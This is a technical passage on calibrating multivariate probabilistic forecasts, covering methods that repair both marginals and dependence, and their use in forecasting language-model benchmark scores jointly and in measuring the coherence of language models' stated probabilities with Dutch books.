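|---|---|---|---|
| A | (50, 35) | 2 and 2 | (62, 46) |
| B | (70, 44) | 4 and 3 | (72, 51) |
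| C | (61, 52) | 3 and 4 | (66, 59) |
| D | (45, 20) | 1 and 1 | (58, 40) |

Each output keeps its four values, so the marginals don't change. The forecast totals run from 98 to 125. If the analyst had paired the highest coding score with the lowest mathematics score, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on, the totals would have run only from 112 to 117.

Ensemble copula coupling uses the model's raw draws as the template. The recalibrated values keep the rank order of the raw ones, so each output is changed by an increasing map and the copula stays the same. The method therefore assumes that the raw model already has the right dependence between outputs, which was not true of the wind-speed forecasts.

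The Schaake shuffle assumes that the uncertainty about a new outcome has the same dependence between outputs as past outcomes had, which can be wrong if much of the variation in past outcomes was predictable. Suppose two benchmark scores share a predictable component with variance 3 across models, and each has an independent forecast error with variance 1. Past scores then have a correlation of 0.75, even though the forecast errors are uncorrelated. A forecaster who uses the correlation of past scores would overstate the chance that both forecasts are too high. Past PIT values are a better template here because they measure each outcome relative to its own forecast.

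### Localised PIT mappings

*Calibrated Multivariate Regression with Localized PIT Mappings* reuses whole vectors of past PIT values, which repairs the marginals and the dependence together. For each new case, the analyst takes three steps:

1. Compute the PIT of every output in each past case, and keep the values from one case together as a vector.
2. Find the k past cases whose inputs are most similar to the new one.
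3. Turn each of their PIT vectors into a possible outcome by applying the inverse of the new case's forecast CDF to each output.

If the forecast for each of two scores is normal with mean 70 and standard deviation 5, a past case with PIT values of 0.9 and 0.8 becomes the outcome (76.4, 74.2). If both scores tended to be surprisingly high together in past cases, they will also tend to be high together in the repaired forecast.

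The method works because Yⱼ = Fⱼ⁻¹(Zⱼ) for each continuous output, where Zⱼ is its PIT. Drawing the PIT vector from its true distribution and applying these inverses therefore gives a draw from the outcome's true distribution. The analyst must assume that the PIT vectors of similar past cases follow the same distribution as the new case's PIT vector.

This version gives only k draws, and none can be more extreme than the PIT values already seen. A second version trains a normalizing flow to generate PIT vectors for any input. It takes more computation but can produce any number of draws. Both versions repaired the marginals and the copula PIT in every scenario of Ziegel and Gneiting's eight-forecaster simulation.

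The paper also repairs daily forecasts of five currencies against the US dollar. The original model treated the currencies as independent, while the repair estimated their dependence from the 100 most recent PIT vectors. The euro and the pound tend to move together, with a Kendall's tau of 0.68, so the original intervals for the exchange rate between them were too wide. The repair narrowed them, although it did not target that rate directly. A hundred cases leave considerable uncertainty about the dependence. If the cases were independent of one another and had a sample correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval for the true correlation would run from 0.34 to 0.63.

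A second application combines separate models of low weight for height and recent fever, fitted to data on 24,286 children in India. In all 438 districts, the repaired forecast gave a lower risk of having both conditions than the original did. At least some of this change probably comes from the marginals, since the original model overestimated the risk of low weight for a typical child.

### Recalibrating density levels

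*Sampling-based Multi-dimensional Recalibration* (Chung, Char and Schneider, 2024) recalibrates the density level, which measures how close an outcome is to the forecast's most likely values. The analyst first finds how often past outcomes fell at each density level. For a new case, the analyst generates many draws from the forecast, sorts them by density, and resamples them to match those frequencies. For example, if 30% of past outcomes fell in the least likely tenth of the forecast, an analyst with 1,000 draws would take 30% of the new sample from the 100 draws with the lowest density.

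*Multivariate Latent Recalibration for Conditional Normalizing Flows* lists several drawbacks of this method. The method produces duplicate draws and gives no formula for the repaired density, so nobody can compute its log score. It also adds error by sorting the draws into bins, and it must generate many draws for every case.

A more basic limitation is that resampling changes the total probability at each density level but not how that probability is spread among outcomes at that level. If two outcomes have equal forecast density but one is actually ten times as likely, the repaired forecast will still give them equal density. Desobry and colleagues report that Chung and colleagues recognised a related problem, that the method has difficulty recovering the dependence between outputs when the original forecast is poor. A further step can correct the model itself, but so far only for normal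 forecasts.

### Latent recalibration

Latent recalibration uses a similar idea for normalizing flows, which turn a vector of standard normal noise into an outcome. If the flow is right, running it backwards from observed outcomes gives vectors that look like standard normal noise, and their lengths follow a known distribution. The repair changes the lengths:

1. Run the flow backwards from each outcome in the calibration data, and record the length L of the resulting noise vector.
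2. Estimate the CDF of these lengths, F_L.
3. To make a forecast, draw a standard normal noise vector and find the percentile of its length. Stretch or shrink the vector to the length at the same percentile of F_L, without changing its direction, and run the flow forwards.

With two outputs, the median length of a standard normal vector is 1.18. If the median length in the calibration data is 1.5, the method stretches a noise vector of length 1.18 to 1.5. Forecast lengths then have the CDF F_L, so the PIT of an observed length L is F_L(L), which is uniform. When F_L is estimated from n separate calibration cases, the PIT's distribution differs from uniform by at most about 1/(n + 1) at any level, on average over possible calibration sets. If the analyst smooths F_L, the repaired forecast also has an explicit density.

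The paper tested latent recalibration on 29 data sets with 2 to 16 outputs. Before the repair, the average gap between the PIT distribution for the length and the uniform distribution was as high as 0.3, out of a possible 0.5. The repair consistently reduced this gap. The log score improved on most data sets, while the energy score hardly changed. Density-level calibration also improved on most data sets, often about as much as with resampling. These experiments reused the validation data for the repair, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to them.

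In a further test on photographs of animal faces, each image had 196,608 outputs. The repair reduced the gap from 0.474 to 0.009, but the log score improved only from 5.477 to 5.465 bits per output. A gap near the maximum may reflect a very small error, because the length of a noise vector with so many components hardly varies. The length is about 443, with a standard deviation of 0.7, so a 1% error in scale shifts it by more than six standard deviations. When the test images lacked the noise added during training, the gap fell by a similar amount, from 0.487 to 0.009, but the log score improved much more, from 4.735 to 4.344.

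Changing only the lengths of the latent vectors can't repair every kind of dependence. Suppose again that two standard normal outputs have a correlation of 0.6, and a forecaster has the right marginals but assumes independence. The simplest flow for this forecast returns the noise unchanged. The forecast density depends only on the distance from the centre, so latent recalibration and density-level resampling make the same correction here. Both give the distance its true distribution but leave every direction equally likely. The repaired forecast therefore still has zero correlation, and its 90% interval for the total still covers only 81% of outcomes.

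The repair also slightly damages the marginals, which were correct before. It gives each output a 1.6% chance of falling more than 2.58 standard deviations from its mean, when the true chance is 1%. An analyst who checked only the density level or the latent length would find no error.

### Penalising miscalibration during training

Post-hoc methods take the trained model as given. Laajil and colleagues instead add a penalty to the training loss, so that the network can change its whole joint forecast:

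loss = average score + λ · average over levels u of |u − share of PIT values at most u|

The score is the log score, and the PIT values come from one chosen summary. The algorithm estimates these values from draws for each batch of training cases. The share of PIT values below a level changes in jumps, which gradient-based training can't use, so the algorithm replaces each count with a smooth curve. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

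This approach assumes that the network is flexible enough to fix the error and that PIT values on the training data resemble those on new data. The penalty pools cases, so on its own it would miss errors that cancel across cases. The log score discourages such errors by rewarding forecasts that are accurate for each case.

Laajil and colleagues tested the penalty on the 18 data sets mentioned earlier, using a network whose forecast was a mixture of five joint normal distributions. They highlight six data sets where the calibration error, the average gap in the formula, fell from between 0.061 and 0.114 to about 0.02. The starting values are for the principal-component summary only, while the final values cover seven summaries. The next table compares each summary with its own starting value and gives medians over all 18 data sets.

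| Summary | Median error without penalty | Median error with a penalty on that summary |
|---|---|---|
| Marginals | 0.104 | 0.028 |
| Mean | 0.084 | 0.025 |
| Spread | 0.101 | 0.031 |
| Dependence | 0.075 | 0.024 |
| Principal components | 0.086 | 0.033 |
| Density level | 0.188 | 0.037 |
| Joint CDF | 0.145 | 0.028 |

The density-level error hardly changed on four data sets, where it remained between 0.30 and 0.43. Desobry and colleagues, who ran the same experiments, suggest that a mixture of normal distributions may not fit these data.

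Neither paper found a systematic loss of accuracy in the log score or the energy score, which shows that calibration can improve without much loss. However, both chose λ separately for each data set and summary, and their tuning rule allowed some loss of accuracy by accepting any value that raised the energy score by no more than 10% on validation data.

### Does repairing one summary help the others?

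Desobry and colleagues measured how a penalty on one summary affected the rest. These are the errors on a data set called "air":

| Penalty on | Marginals | Mean | Spread | Dependence | Joint CDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.099 | 0.093 | 0.198 | 0.060 | 0.158 |
| Marginals | 0.041 | 0.043 | 0.114 | 0.046 | 0.045 |
| Mean | 0.059 | 0.027 | 0.158 | 0.061 | 0.091 |
| Spread | 0.114 | 0.129 | 0.024 | 0.069 | 0.140 |
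| Dependence | 0.094 | 0.091 | 0.200 | 0.027 | 0.142 |
| Joint CDF | 0.062 | 0.098 | 0.200 | 0.057 | 0.033 |
| Marginals and spread | 0.037 | 0.043 | 0.024 | 0.050 | 0.059 |

Penalising the marginals improved every summary in the table, but penalising the spread made the mean and the marginals worse. The dependence penalty improved little besides the dependence summary. Penalising the marginals and the spread together worked well for both.

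On all six data sets with such comparisons, the penalty on the marginals also reduced the error on the dependence summary. This is consistent with the proof about separate recalibration, because the penalty changes the network's weights and so can also change the copula. But errors in the marginals can distort the dependence summary too, so the reduced error doesn't show that the copula improved.

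Adding more summaries to the penalty doesn't always improve the repair. When Laajil and colleagues trained with a penalty that combined the marginals with all the other summaries, the median error on the marginals fell only to 0.07, compared with 0.03 when they penalised the marginals alone. On the "air" data, the error on the spread fell only from 0.198 to 0.191. An analyst should therefore penalise the summaries that matter for the decision and measure the others after the repair.

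### Joint prediction regions

Conformal prediction gives a region instead of a full distribution, with a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model being right. *A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression* (Dheur, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) compares nine methods for several outputs. Each starts from a conformity score, which measures how badly an outcome fits the forecast. The analyst computes this score for n calibration cases and uses the kth smallest as a threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The region for a new case contains every outcome whose score is no higher than the threshold.

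The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. If there are no ties, the new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, so the region contains the outcome with probability k/(n + 1). With 27 calibration cases and a target of 90%, k is 26 and the coverage is 26/28, or about 93%.

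For the five benchmark intervals, the analyst could divide each error by its forecast standard deviation and use the largest result as the score. The region is then a box that contains the outcome exactly when all five intervals hold. If the scaled errors are standard normal and independent, each interval has to extend 2.31 standard deviations either side of the forecast for all five to hold 90% of the time. If the scaled errors are always equal, 1.64 is enough. The analyst can set the width from the calibration cases without estimating the copula.

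Boxes can be larger than necessary, because they include corners where outcomes may be very unlikely. Other methods produce different shapes:

- Density thresholds include every outcome above a certain forecast density. With the same threshold for all inputs, the region can be empty when the forecast is very spread out. Setting the threshold by the density level lets it adapt to each input, and in a simulated example by Dheur and colleagues, the resulting regions closely matched the true ones.
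- Balls around draws need only a model that can generate samples, but the region may break up into disconnected pieces. A newer version adjusts the size of the balls to each input.
- Latent regions start with a ball of noise vectors and pass it through a normalizing flow. This is cheap to compute and allows curved shapes.

The guarantee applies to average coverage, so a region with 90% coverage overall may cover 99% of easy cases and 81% of an equal number of hard ones. Dheur and colleagues cite a proof that no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every input without further assumptions. With their two new classes of scores, coverage for each input approaches 90% as the calibration set grows, provided the underlying model is accurate.

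A region also doesn't supply a joint distribution. If a box contains all five scores 90% of the time, the chance that all five fall below it could be anything from 0 to 10%. Constructing regions at every coverage level doesn't solve this, because it only calibrates the distribution of the conformity score. *Multivariate Latent Recalibration for Conditional Normalizing Flows* proves that latent conformal regions coincide with those of latent recalibration when F_L is the conformal estimate from the calibration data. They therefore have the same weakness in the example with correlation 0.6, where the regions are circles with the right coverage but the true distribution is elliptical.

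### How repairs fail

A repair can overfit the dependence, especially when there are many outputs and few cases. Ten outputs have 45 pairwise correlations. If an analyst estimates them from 27 cases in which the outputs are independent, the largest will typically be nearly 0.5 in absolute value. A re-pairing method would copy this accidental pattern into every forecast. With more outputs than cases, the estimated covariance matrix also implies that some combinations of outputs have no uncertainty. The analyst can reduce these errors by shrinking the estimated correlations towards a common value, and should test the repair on cases that were not used to fit it.

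Reusing the training data to repair a forecast causes a related problem, because a model's errors are smaller on its training data than on new data. In a linear regression with 20 coefficients and 100 training cases, the average squared error is about 80% of the noise variance on the training data and at least 120% on new data. Intervals calibrated to 90% coverage on the training errors would cover a little over 80% of new cases. The currency study and the image experiment both reused training data for their repairs.

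Conditions may also change between calibration and use. Suppose two standard normal outputs had a correlation of 0.2 in the calibration data but now have a correlation of 0.7. A forecast that keeps the old correlation gives a 90% interval for their total that covers only 83% of outcomes. Checking each output separately would not reveal the change. Conformal regions for the two outputs also lose their coverage guarantee, because the new cases are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. Using only recent cases helps the repair adapt, but with a window of 100 days, half the cases still come from the old conditions 50 days after a sudden change.

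A repair can calibrate a forecast on average but not for each kind of input. Suppose the errors on two outputs have a correlation of 0.8 for half of all inputs and −0.8 for the other half, so the overall correlation is zero. If an analyst repairs the forecast using PIT vectors from all the cases together, the 90% interval for the sum of the two outputs has the right coverage overall, but it covers 80% of outcomes in the first group and almost 100% in the second.

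Local methods address this by letting the repair depend on the input. For a single output, *Towards Instance-Wise Calibration* trains a model to predict, for each input, the probability that the PIT falls below any given level. This predicted distribution replaces the single map G. For the unknown parameters of a simulator, *CP4SBI* (2025) replaces one conformal threshold for all inputs with local calibration. Localised PIT mappings repair the joint forecast using only similar cases.

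A more local repair has fewer cases to use. If an analyst divides 27 past models equally into three kinds, each group has nine. An observed correlation of 0.5 in one group would then have a 95% interval from −0.25 to 0.87, so the analyst could not tell whether the true correlation was positive.

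## Predicting scores on many benchmarks at once

An analyst could apply these tests and repairs to the benchmark forecasts from the first section. Benchmark scores are strongly correlated, so a model that beats another on one benchmark usually beats it on most others. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, attributes much of this pattern to model size. Methods that infer hidden abilities from scores without treating size separately tend to find one dominant factor, which is mostly a proxy for size.

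A few numbers can therefore summarise many scores. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) found that two principal components explain 90% of the variance in the scores of 5,452 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Eight components were needed to explain the same share for 118 models on a more varied set of 114 benchmarks.

Smola predicts a new model's missing scores from a few known ones. The method treats standardised scores as jointly normal, so it also implies a correlation between any two prediction errors. Suppose every pair of benchmarks has correlation ρ. Once the analyst knows k scores, the errors on any two other benchmarks have correlation

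ρ/(1 + kρ)

With ρ = 0.8, the correlation between errors is 0.44 after one known score and 0.16 after five. Strongly correlated scores can have weakly correlated errors because the known scores already account for most of what the benchmarks share. Real benchmarks are less uniform, though. Two coding benchmarks may share something that can't be predicted from mathematics scores, and their errors would then stay strongly correlated. Smola judges the predictions by the share of variance they explain, which doesn't test the error correlations.

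### BenchPress

BenchPress works with a much emptier table, in which only 2,604 of 11,172 cells have a score. It converts each percentage score s to log-odds, ln(s/(100 − s)), standardises each benchmark, and predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + uₘ · v_b

The model offset captures general strength. The last term uses the vectors uₘ and v_b, which have two numbers each, to let a model be better at some kinds of task than others.

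Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two numbers because this "rank-2" version predicted hidden scores best. They also found that two components explain over 90% of the variance in each of four gap-free blocks of the table. This is less surprising because the blocks are small. One has 13 benchmarks but only six models, and six models can differ from their average in at most five independent directions. In the completed table, the first component measures general capability, and all 133 benchmarks contribute to it in the same direction. The second separates long-context and coding tests from web search and competition mathematics.

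The median error of 4.6 points comes from a test that hid half of each model's scores. On an August 2026 update with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median error was 4.4 points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also gave a language model, GPT-5.5, the scores of five similar models and asked it to predict the same hidden scores. Its median error was 3.5 points with the names of the models and benchmarks and 4.7 points without them. They suspect the names let it draw on memorised results. GPT-5.5 gave one number per score, so its answers contain no joint forecast.

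A harder test used 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1. For each one, BenchPress trained only on models released earlier, saw a few of the new model's scores and predicted the rest. The table gives median errors in points, including those for the three models with the most scores:

| Scores revealed | Median of all 27 models | Gemini 2.5 Pro (65 scores) | GPT-5 (67 scores) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (79 scores) |
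|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 7.1 | 14.0 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 5.7 |

The improvement in the second column comes partly from counting each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. Grok 3 Beta, for example, has only 21 scores, so revealing ten makes ten of its 21 errors zero, and the median error is the smallest of the other eleven. This matters less for the three models with many scores, and their errors with ten revealed scores are well above 2.6 points.

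### What the BenchPress intervals cover

To set its intervals, BenchPress first estimates the likely size r of each error, based on how much several prediction methods disagree and how much data the table has on similar models and benchmarks. It then finds the 90th percentile of |error|/r among other hidden scores and multiplies each new r by it. If that percentile were 2.5, a score with r = 4 would get an interval of ±10 points.

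The resulting 90% intervals are about 27 points wide, even though the median error is only 4.6 points, because a minority of predictions miss by much more than the median.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos measured the coverage of 80% intervals on 23 benchmarks with at least 30 scores each. Between 79.8% and 80.0% of the intervals contained the score, depending on how many other scores on that benchmark the program had been given. They report only widths for the 90% intervals and only point errors for the 27 new releases. The claim that nine in ten intervals will contain a future model's score therefore depends on the conformal argument, which assumes that new errors resemble old ones.

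The coverage figures also count each score separately, so they would be the same whether the intervals missed a fifth of each model's benchmark scores or all the benchmark scores of a fifth of the models.

### A latent-variable scaling model

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, use information about how developers built each model. They group models into families that share an architecture and training procedure, and describe each model by four abilities, which form a vector:

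θ = α + βᵀx

Here x contains the logarithm of the model's size, the logarithm of the amount of training text, and their product. The matrix β describes how abilities grow with scale and is the same for all families. The vector α gives the family's own strength in each ability. It follows a joint normal distribution, so these strengths can be correlated.

The expected score on benchmark j then depends on the abilities:

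ηⱼ = λⱼ · θ + bⱼ

μⱼ = γⱼ + (1 − γⱼ)/(1 + e^(−ηⱼ))

The weights λⱼ measure how much the benchmark draws on each ability, bⱼ is how easy the benchmark is, and γⱼ is the score from pure guessing. The actual score follows a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1, with mean μⱼ and variance μⱼ(1 − μⱼ)/(1 + φⱼ). For example, on a four-choice test with γ = 0.25, η = 1 and φ = 50, the expected score is 79.8% and its standard deviation is 5.6 points.

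The framework assumes that all scores in a family are independent given α and the other parameters. Errors on different benchmarks are linked only because the forecaster is unsure about these parameters, just as tosses of the "always heads" or "always tails" coin were linked by uncertainty about the coin.

Cai and colleagues fitted this model to the scores of 285 language models, from 170 families, on 12 benchmarks. To predict one score, they repeatedly drew the parameters and α from their estimated distributions, simulated a score from each draw, and took the middle 95% of the simulated scores as the interval. They tested this on about ten models for which smaller models from the same family were in the data used for fitting, and report that nearly all the intervals contained the actual score.

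With at most about 120 intervals, a forecaster whose 95% intervals were calibrated would expect around six misses, so "nearly all" fits both calibrated intervals and overly wide ones. The phrase also doesn't show whether the misses came from one model or several. With calibrated intervals, all 12 would hold for 54% of models if errors were independent, and for 95% if errors always moved together.

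### The joint forecast the model already implies

Like Zeng and Papailiopoulos, Cai and colleagues check their intervals one benchmark at a time. But their framework implies a full joint distribution, and a small change to their procedure would produce it. The analyst would draw the parameters and α once, simulate all 12 scores from that draw, and keep them together as a vector. Making a new draw for each benchmark would lose the dependence between scores.

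Cai and colleagues found that most of the width of their intervals comes from the beta distribution's noise, with much less from uncertainty about α and the parameters. The framework assumes that this noise is independent across benchmarks. If it makes up 80% of the error variance on each of two benchmarks, the errors can have a correlation of at most 0.2. The joint forecast therefore implies that, for a new member of a family with plenty of data, errors on different benchmarks will be almost uncorrelated.

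There is good reason to doubt this, because the equation for θ has no term for the individual model. Two models from one family with the same size and amount of training text must therefore have the same abilities. If the developer trained one of them on better data and it scored higher on everything, then under the framework the higher scores could only be 12 separate chance errors. A joint check would show a positive correlation between the errors, which checking the 12 intervals separately might miss.

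For a completely new family, the forecaster knows much less about α, so the same framework would predict stronger dependence.

Errors in a benchmark's own parameters, by contrast, shift the forecasts for every model on that benchmark. In simulations with 200 families and ten benchmarks, the 95% intervals for bⱼ contained the true value only 53% of the time on the worst benchmark.

### Ten intervals at once

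Suppose someone wants to skip ten expensive evaluations and rely on a 90% prediction interval for each score instead. The bounds in the second section allow the chance that all ten intervals contain the true scores to be anywhere from 0 to 90%. If the misses are independent, the chance is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

If the errors are jointly normal and every pair has the same correlation, the chance rises slowly at first:

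| Correlation between errors | Chance that all ten intervals hold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 35% |
| 0.2 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 51% |
| 0.8 | 70% |
| 1 | 90% |

In every row, the expected number of misses is one, so a higher chance that all ten intervals hold comes with a higher chance of many misses. The chance that at least five intervals miss rises from 0.2% when errors are independent to 4% when the correlation is 0.5.

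Misses can also occur together even when errors are uncorrelated. Suppose the intervals cover 99% of scores for half of all models and 81% for the other half, and misses are independent within each model. Average coverage is still 90%, but all ten intervals hold for 51% of models instead of 35%. BenchPress may have this problem, since its typical error varies about 40-fold across models. Its intervals widen for models that look hard to predict, which should remove part of the effect, but only a joint check would show how much remains.

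### How to check a multi-benchmark forecast

A joint check of either method could take five steps:

1. Choose a cut-off date and train only on models released before it. Before looking at any later scores, fix the benchmarks, the test settings, the scores to reveal, the summaries and any capability thresholds.
2. For each later model, draw about 1,000 complete score vectors from the joint forecast.
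3. Check each benchmark's own PIT histogram, randomising the values for short tests whose scores move in large steps.
4. Check three summaries of the whole vector: the mean score, the largest surprise and the number of thresholds crossed.
5. Shuffle each benchmark's draws separately, which keeps the marginals but makes the benchmarks independent. Compare the joint scores of the original and shuffled forecasts.

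*Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) tests a newer predictor, MatrixFormer, on several benchmark tables, including an earlier BenchPress table. Each test hides the scores of about a tenth of the models, except for 1 to 15 scores per model, and MatrixFormer predicts the rest. Every group of models is held out in turn, so the training data often include models newer than the held-out ones. This tests how well the predictor fills gaps in a table, which is easier than forecasting the next generation of models.

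The second step is straightforward for the latent-variable model and for Smola's normal distribution. BenchPress provides only separate intervals, so the analyst has to add the dependence. The simplest way is to split each error into a part that the model's scores share, A, and a part specific to the benchmark, e_b:

error on benchmark b = r_b · (√ρ · A + √(1 − ρ) · e_b)

If A and e_b are independent standard normal draws and r_b is the standard deviation of the error on benchmark b, then ρ is the correlation between errors on any two benchmarks. The analyst can estimate ρ by dividing each past error by its standard deviation, multiplying the results for each pair of scores from the same model, and averaging the products. This needs only pairs of scores, so missing scores matter less than they would for a method that reuses whole vectors of past errors.

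Zeng and Papailiopoulos have released their data and code, so anyone could make a first estimate without running a new evaluation. Their main experiment produces about 20,000 predictions of hidden scores, and the analyst would only have to group the errors by model. But these predictions repeatedly cover the same 2,604 scores from 84 models, so they provide far less evidence than 20,000 independent predictions would.

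A human expert or a language model could also make joint predictions by describing scenarios, each with a score for every benchmark, instead of giving a separate interval for each benchmark. A hundred such scenarios would serve as a hundred joint draws.

### What the three summaries would show

Suppose the forecast for each of ten benchmarks has a standard deviation of 5 points, and a new model beats the ten forecasts by 4 points on average. If the errors are independent, their mean has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so the PIT of the mean is 0.994 and the result is very surprising. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the mean has a standard deviation of 3.7 points and its PIT is 0.86, which is unremarkable. Over many models, a forecaster who wrongly assumes independence would get a U-shaped PIT histogram for the mean.

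The largest surprise is the largest absolute error after each error is divided by its forecast standard deviation. With ten normal errors, it exceeds 1.83 half the time if they are independent, but only 36% of the time if their correlation is 0.5, because correlated errors are more alike. The same forecaster would therefore get too many low PIT values on this summary. Too many high values would point to a different problem, such as marginals with tails that are too thin.

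The number of thresholds crossed matters most to someone who must prepare for a model with several dangerous capabilities at once. As in the earlier example with ten outputs, wrongly assuming independence gives the right expected number of crossings but understates the chance of many crossings.

An analyst can run these checks on stored forecasts. *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds* similarly measures what the learned dependence contributes to weather forecasts without retraining the 96 models involved.

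### Few independent models

The hardest problem is the shortage of independent cases. The 84 models in BenchPress come from 13 developers, and five of those developers made 63 of them. Of the 27 newly released test models, 11 are from OpenAI and the rest from nine other developers. If the errors of models from the same developer are as closely related as in the earlier sample-size example, the 27 models provide about as much information on the correlation between two benchmarks as eight independent models would.

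Pooling all pairs of benchmarks into one correlation helps, but the analyst still has only eight developers' worth of evidence, not 27. An analyst could also hold out whole developers and check whether a correlation estimated from the rest predicts the errors for those held out.

Developers can also create dependence through the way they run tests. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that changing the evaluation software can move a score by more than 5 points. If one developer uses favourable settings throughout, all of its scores may be higher than expected, even if its model isn't better.

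### Scores that developers choose to publish

Few models have a complete vector of scores. Among the gap-free blocks that Zeng and Papailiopoulos examined, the one with four benchmarks has 42 models, but the one with ten has only seven. The analyst can still use incomplete vectors by computing each summary, for both the draws and the outcome, from only the benchmarks on which the model has a score.

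This works if the reason for a gap has nothing to do with the forecast error. But the model's developer supplies many of the scores (about half according to one passage of the BenchPress paper, about four in five according to another), and developers have an incentive to publish good results. Suppose a developer runs ten benchmarks and publishes the five on which the model did best relative to the forecast. Even if the forecast is perfect and the errors are independent, the five published scores will average 0.74 standard deviations above the forecast. The mean of five scores has a forecast standard deviation of only 0.45, so the joint check would wrongly suggest a serious bias.

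Cai and colleagues assume that whether a score is missing is unrelated to its value once the model's abilities are known, and acknowledge that their results could be biased if this is false. The cleanest solution is for an independent evaluator to run the same fixed set of benchmarks on every new model, including benchmarks the developer left out.

### Saturation and drift

Scores near 100% cause problems for both the marginals and the dependence. A symmetric interval of ±10 points around a prediction of 95 extends to 105, so a score can fall below it but not above it. Scores on several saturated benchmarks can then fall below their intervals together but never above them together, and a normal copula can't represent this pattern.

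Surprises shared across benchmarks are also harder to see when scores are near 100%. An unexpected gain of one unit of log-odds raises a score of 50% to 73%, but a score of 95% only to 98%. Surprises in the mean score, measured in points, therefore come mostly from benchmarks where models still score well below 100%. Averaging errors in log-odds gives saturated benchmarks more weight, but a single question can then have a large effect, and a perfect score has to be capped because its log-odds are infinite.

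The relationships between benchmarks can change. BenchPress predicted the newest models better after training on moderately recent ones than on the oldest, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that its two-factor pattern may not last. They also note that benchmark results influence what developers try to improve. If a new training method raised every later model's mathematics scores, all the forecasts would share the same error, and 27 test models would give little more than one observation of that error. Repeating the check with several cut-off dates would show whether the estimated dependence is stable, although each date leaves fewer models for either training or testing.

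## Probabilities that language models state for linked events

Benchmark scores are numeric, but people also ask language models about events that either happen or don't, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates by June. A single such outcome gives little information about the forecast, because its randomised PIT is largely a random draw. Checking many events separately still doesn't test the dependence between them.

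A language model's probabilities for linked events may not form a joint forecast. Unlike a weather model that generates whole vectors, a language model usually answers each question in a separate conversation, and nothing forces the answers to be consistent. For example, it may give an event a 40% chance in one conversation and the opposite event a 70% chance in another.

### Coherence and Dutch books

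A set of stated probabilities is coherent if one joint distribution could produce all of them. For example, the stated probability that two logically unrelated events both occur is coherent with their stated individual probabilities exactly when it lies within the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. Anyone who knows the logical relations between the events can check coherence without waiting for outcomes.

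Bruno de Finetti's 1937 criterion expresses the same property in terms of bets. Suppose a forecaster must buy or sell tickets that pay 1 if an event happens, at a price equal to the stated probability. A Dutch book is a set of trades that makes a profit against the forecaster whatever happens. De Finetti proved that probabilities are coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists. Coherent prices rule out a Dutch book because every trade has an expected profit of zero under the joint distribution they come from, so no set of trades can profit in every case.

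In an example from *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), exactly one of two events must happen, and a forecaster gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. A bettor sells the forecaster a ticket on each event, priced at its stated probability and paying 1 if the event happens. The bettor collects 1.1 and pays out 1, for a certain profit of 0.1.

### Betting against 15 models

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used this criterion to measure incoherence. They collected 365,100 answers about 100 stock-days (one stock on one date). They gave the model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and asked it to forecast the next day's return. Boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 divide returns into four ranges, which form 14 events, alone or combined, such as "between −1 and 1". In the basic set-up, they asked about each event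 in a separate conversation.

A linear program then finds the best Dutch book, which is the set of bets on or against the events with the largest profit in its worst outcome. The stakes can add up to at most 1. This guaranteed profit equals the smallest d for which the probabilities can be made coherent by changing each one by at most d.

In one case, a model gave a 0.4000 chance to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third but total only 0.7833. Suppose a ticket on each range costs its stated probability and pays 1 if the return falls in that range. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one makes a profit of a third of 0.0334, or about 0.011, because the payouts always cancel. Raising each of the first two probabilities by this amount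 and lowering the third by the same amount would remove the inconsistency.

Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, a hundredfold difference. Accuracy, measured by the Brier score (the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 or 0), varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. The models' rankings by profit and by Brier score were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

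The Brier scores are close together partly because a stock's next-day return is hard to predict. A forecaster who ignored the data and always gave each of the four ranges a 25% chance would be perfectly coherent and would score 0.214 on these 14 events whatever happened. At least one model did slightly worse than that.

Questions about joint events made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. When Andrews and Sarkar showed it two stocks and added 16 events, each combining a range for one stock with a range for the other, the average profit rose by 0.0024. Adding events can never lower this measure, so some of the increase could come from asking more questions. So they also compared sets of eight events that differed only in how closely the events were logically linked. The more closely linked sets gave higher profits, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days.

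### One conversation or many

Incoherence depends strongly on how the questions are asked. When GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 events in a single query, its incoherence fell almost to the level that rounding would produce. In separate conversations, irrelevant remarks, including a note that the user's phone battery was at 70%, increased the incoherence. Because 95% of answers were the same all five times a question was asked, averaging the five answers helped little, and the incoherence is therefore mostly systematic.

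Filbry and colleagues found a similar pattern with three other models and 30 sets of linked questions about future events. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, Dutch books were possible in more than half of the sets for almost every combination of model and type of check. With the questions in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

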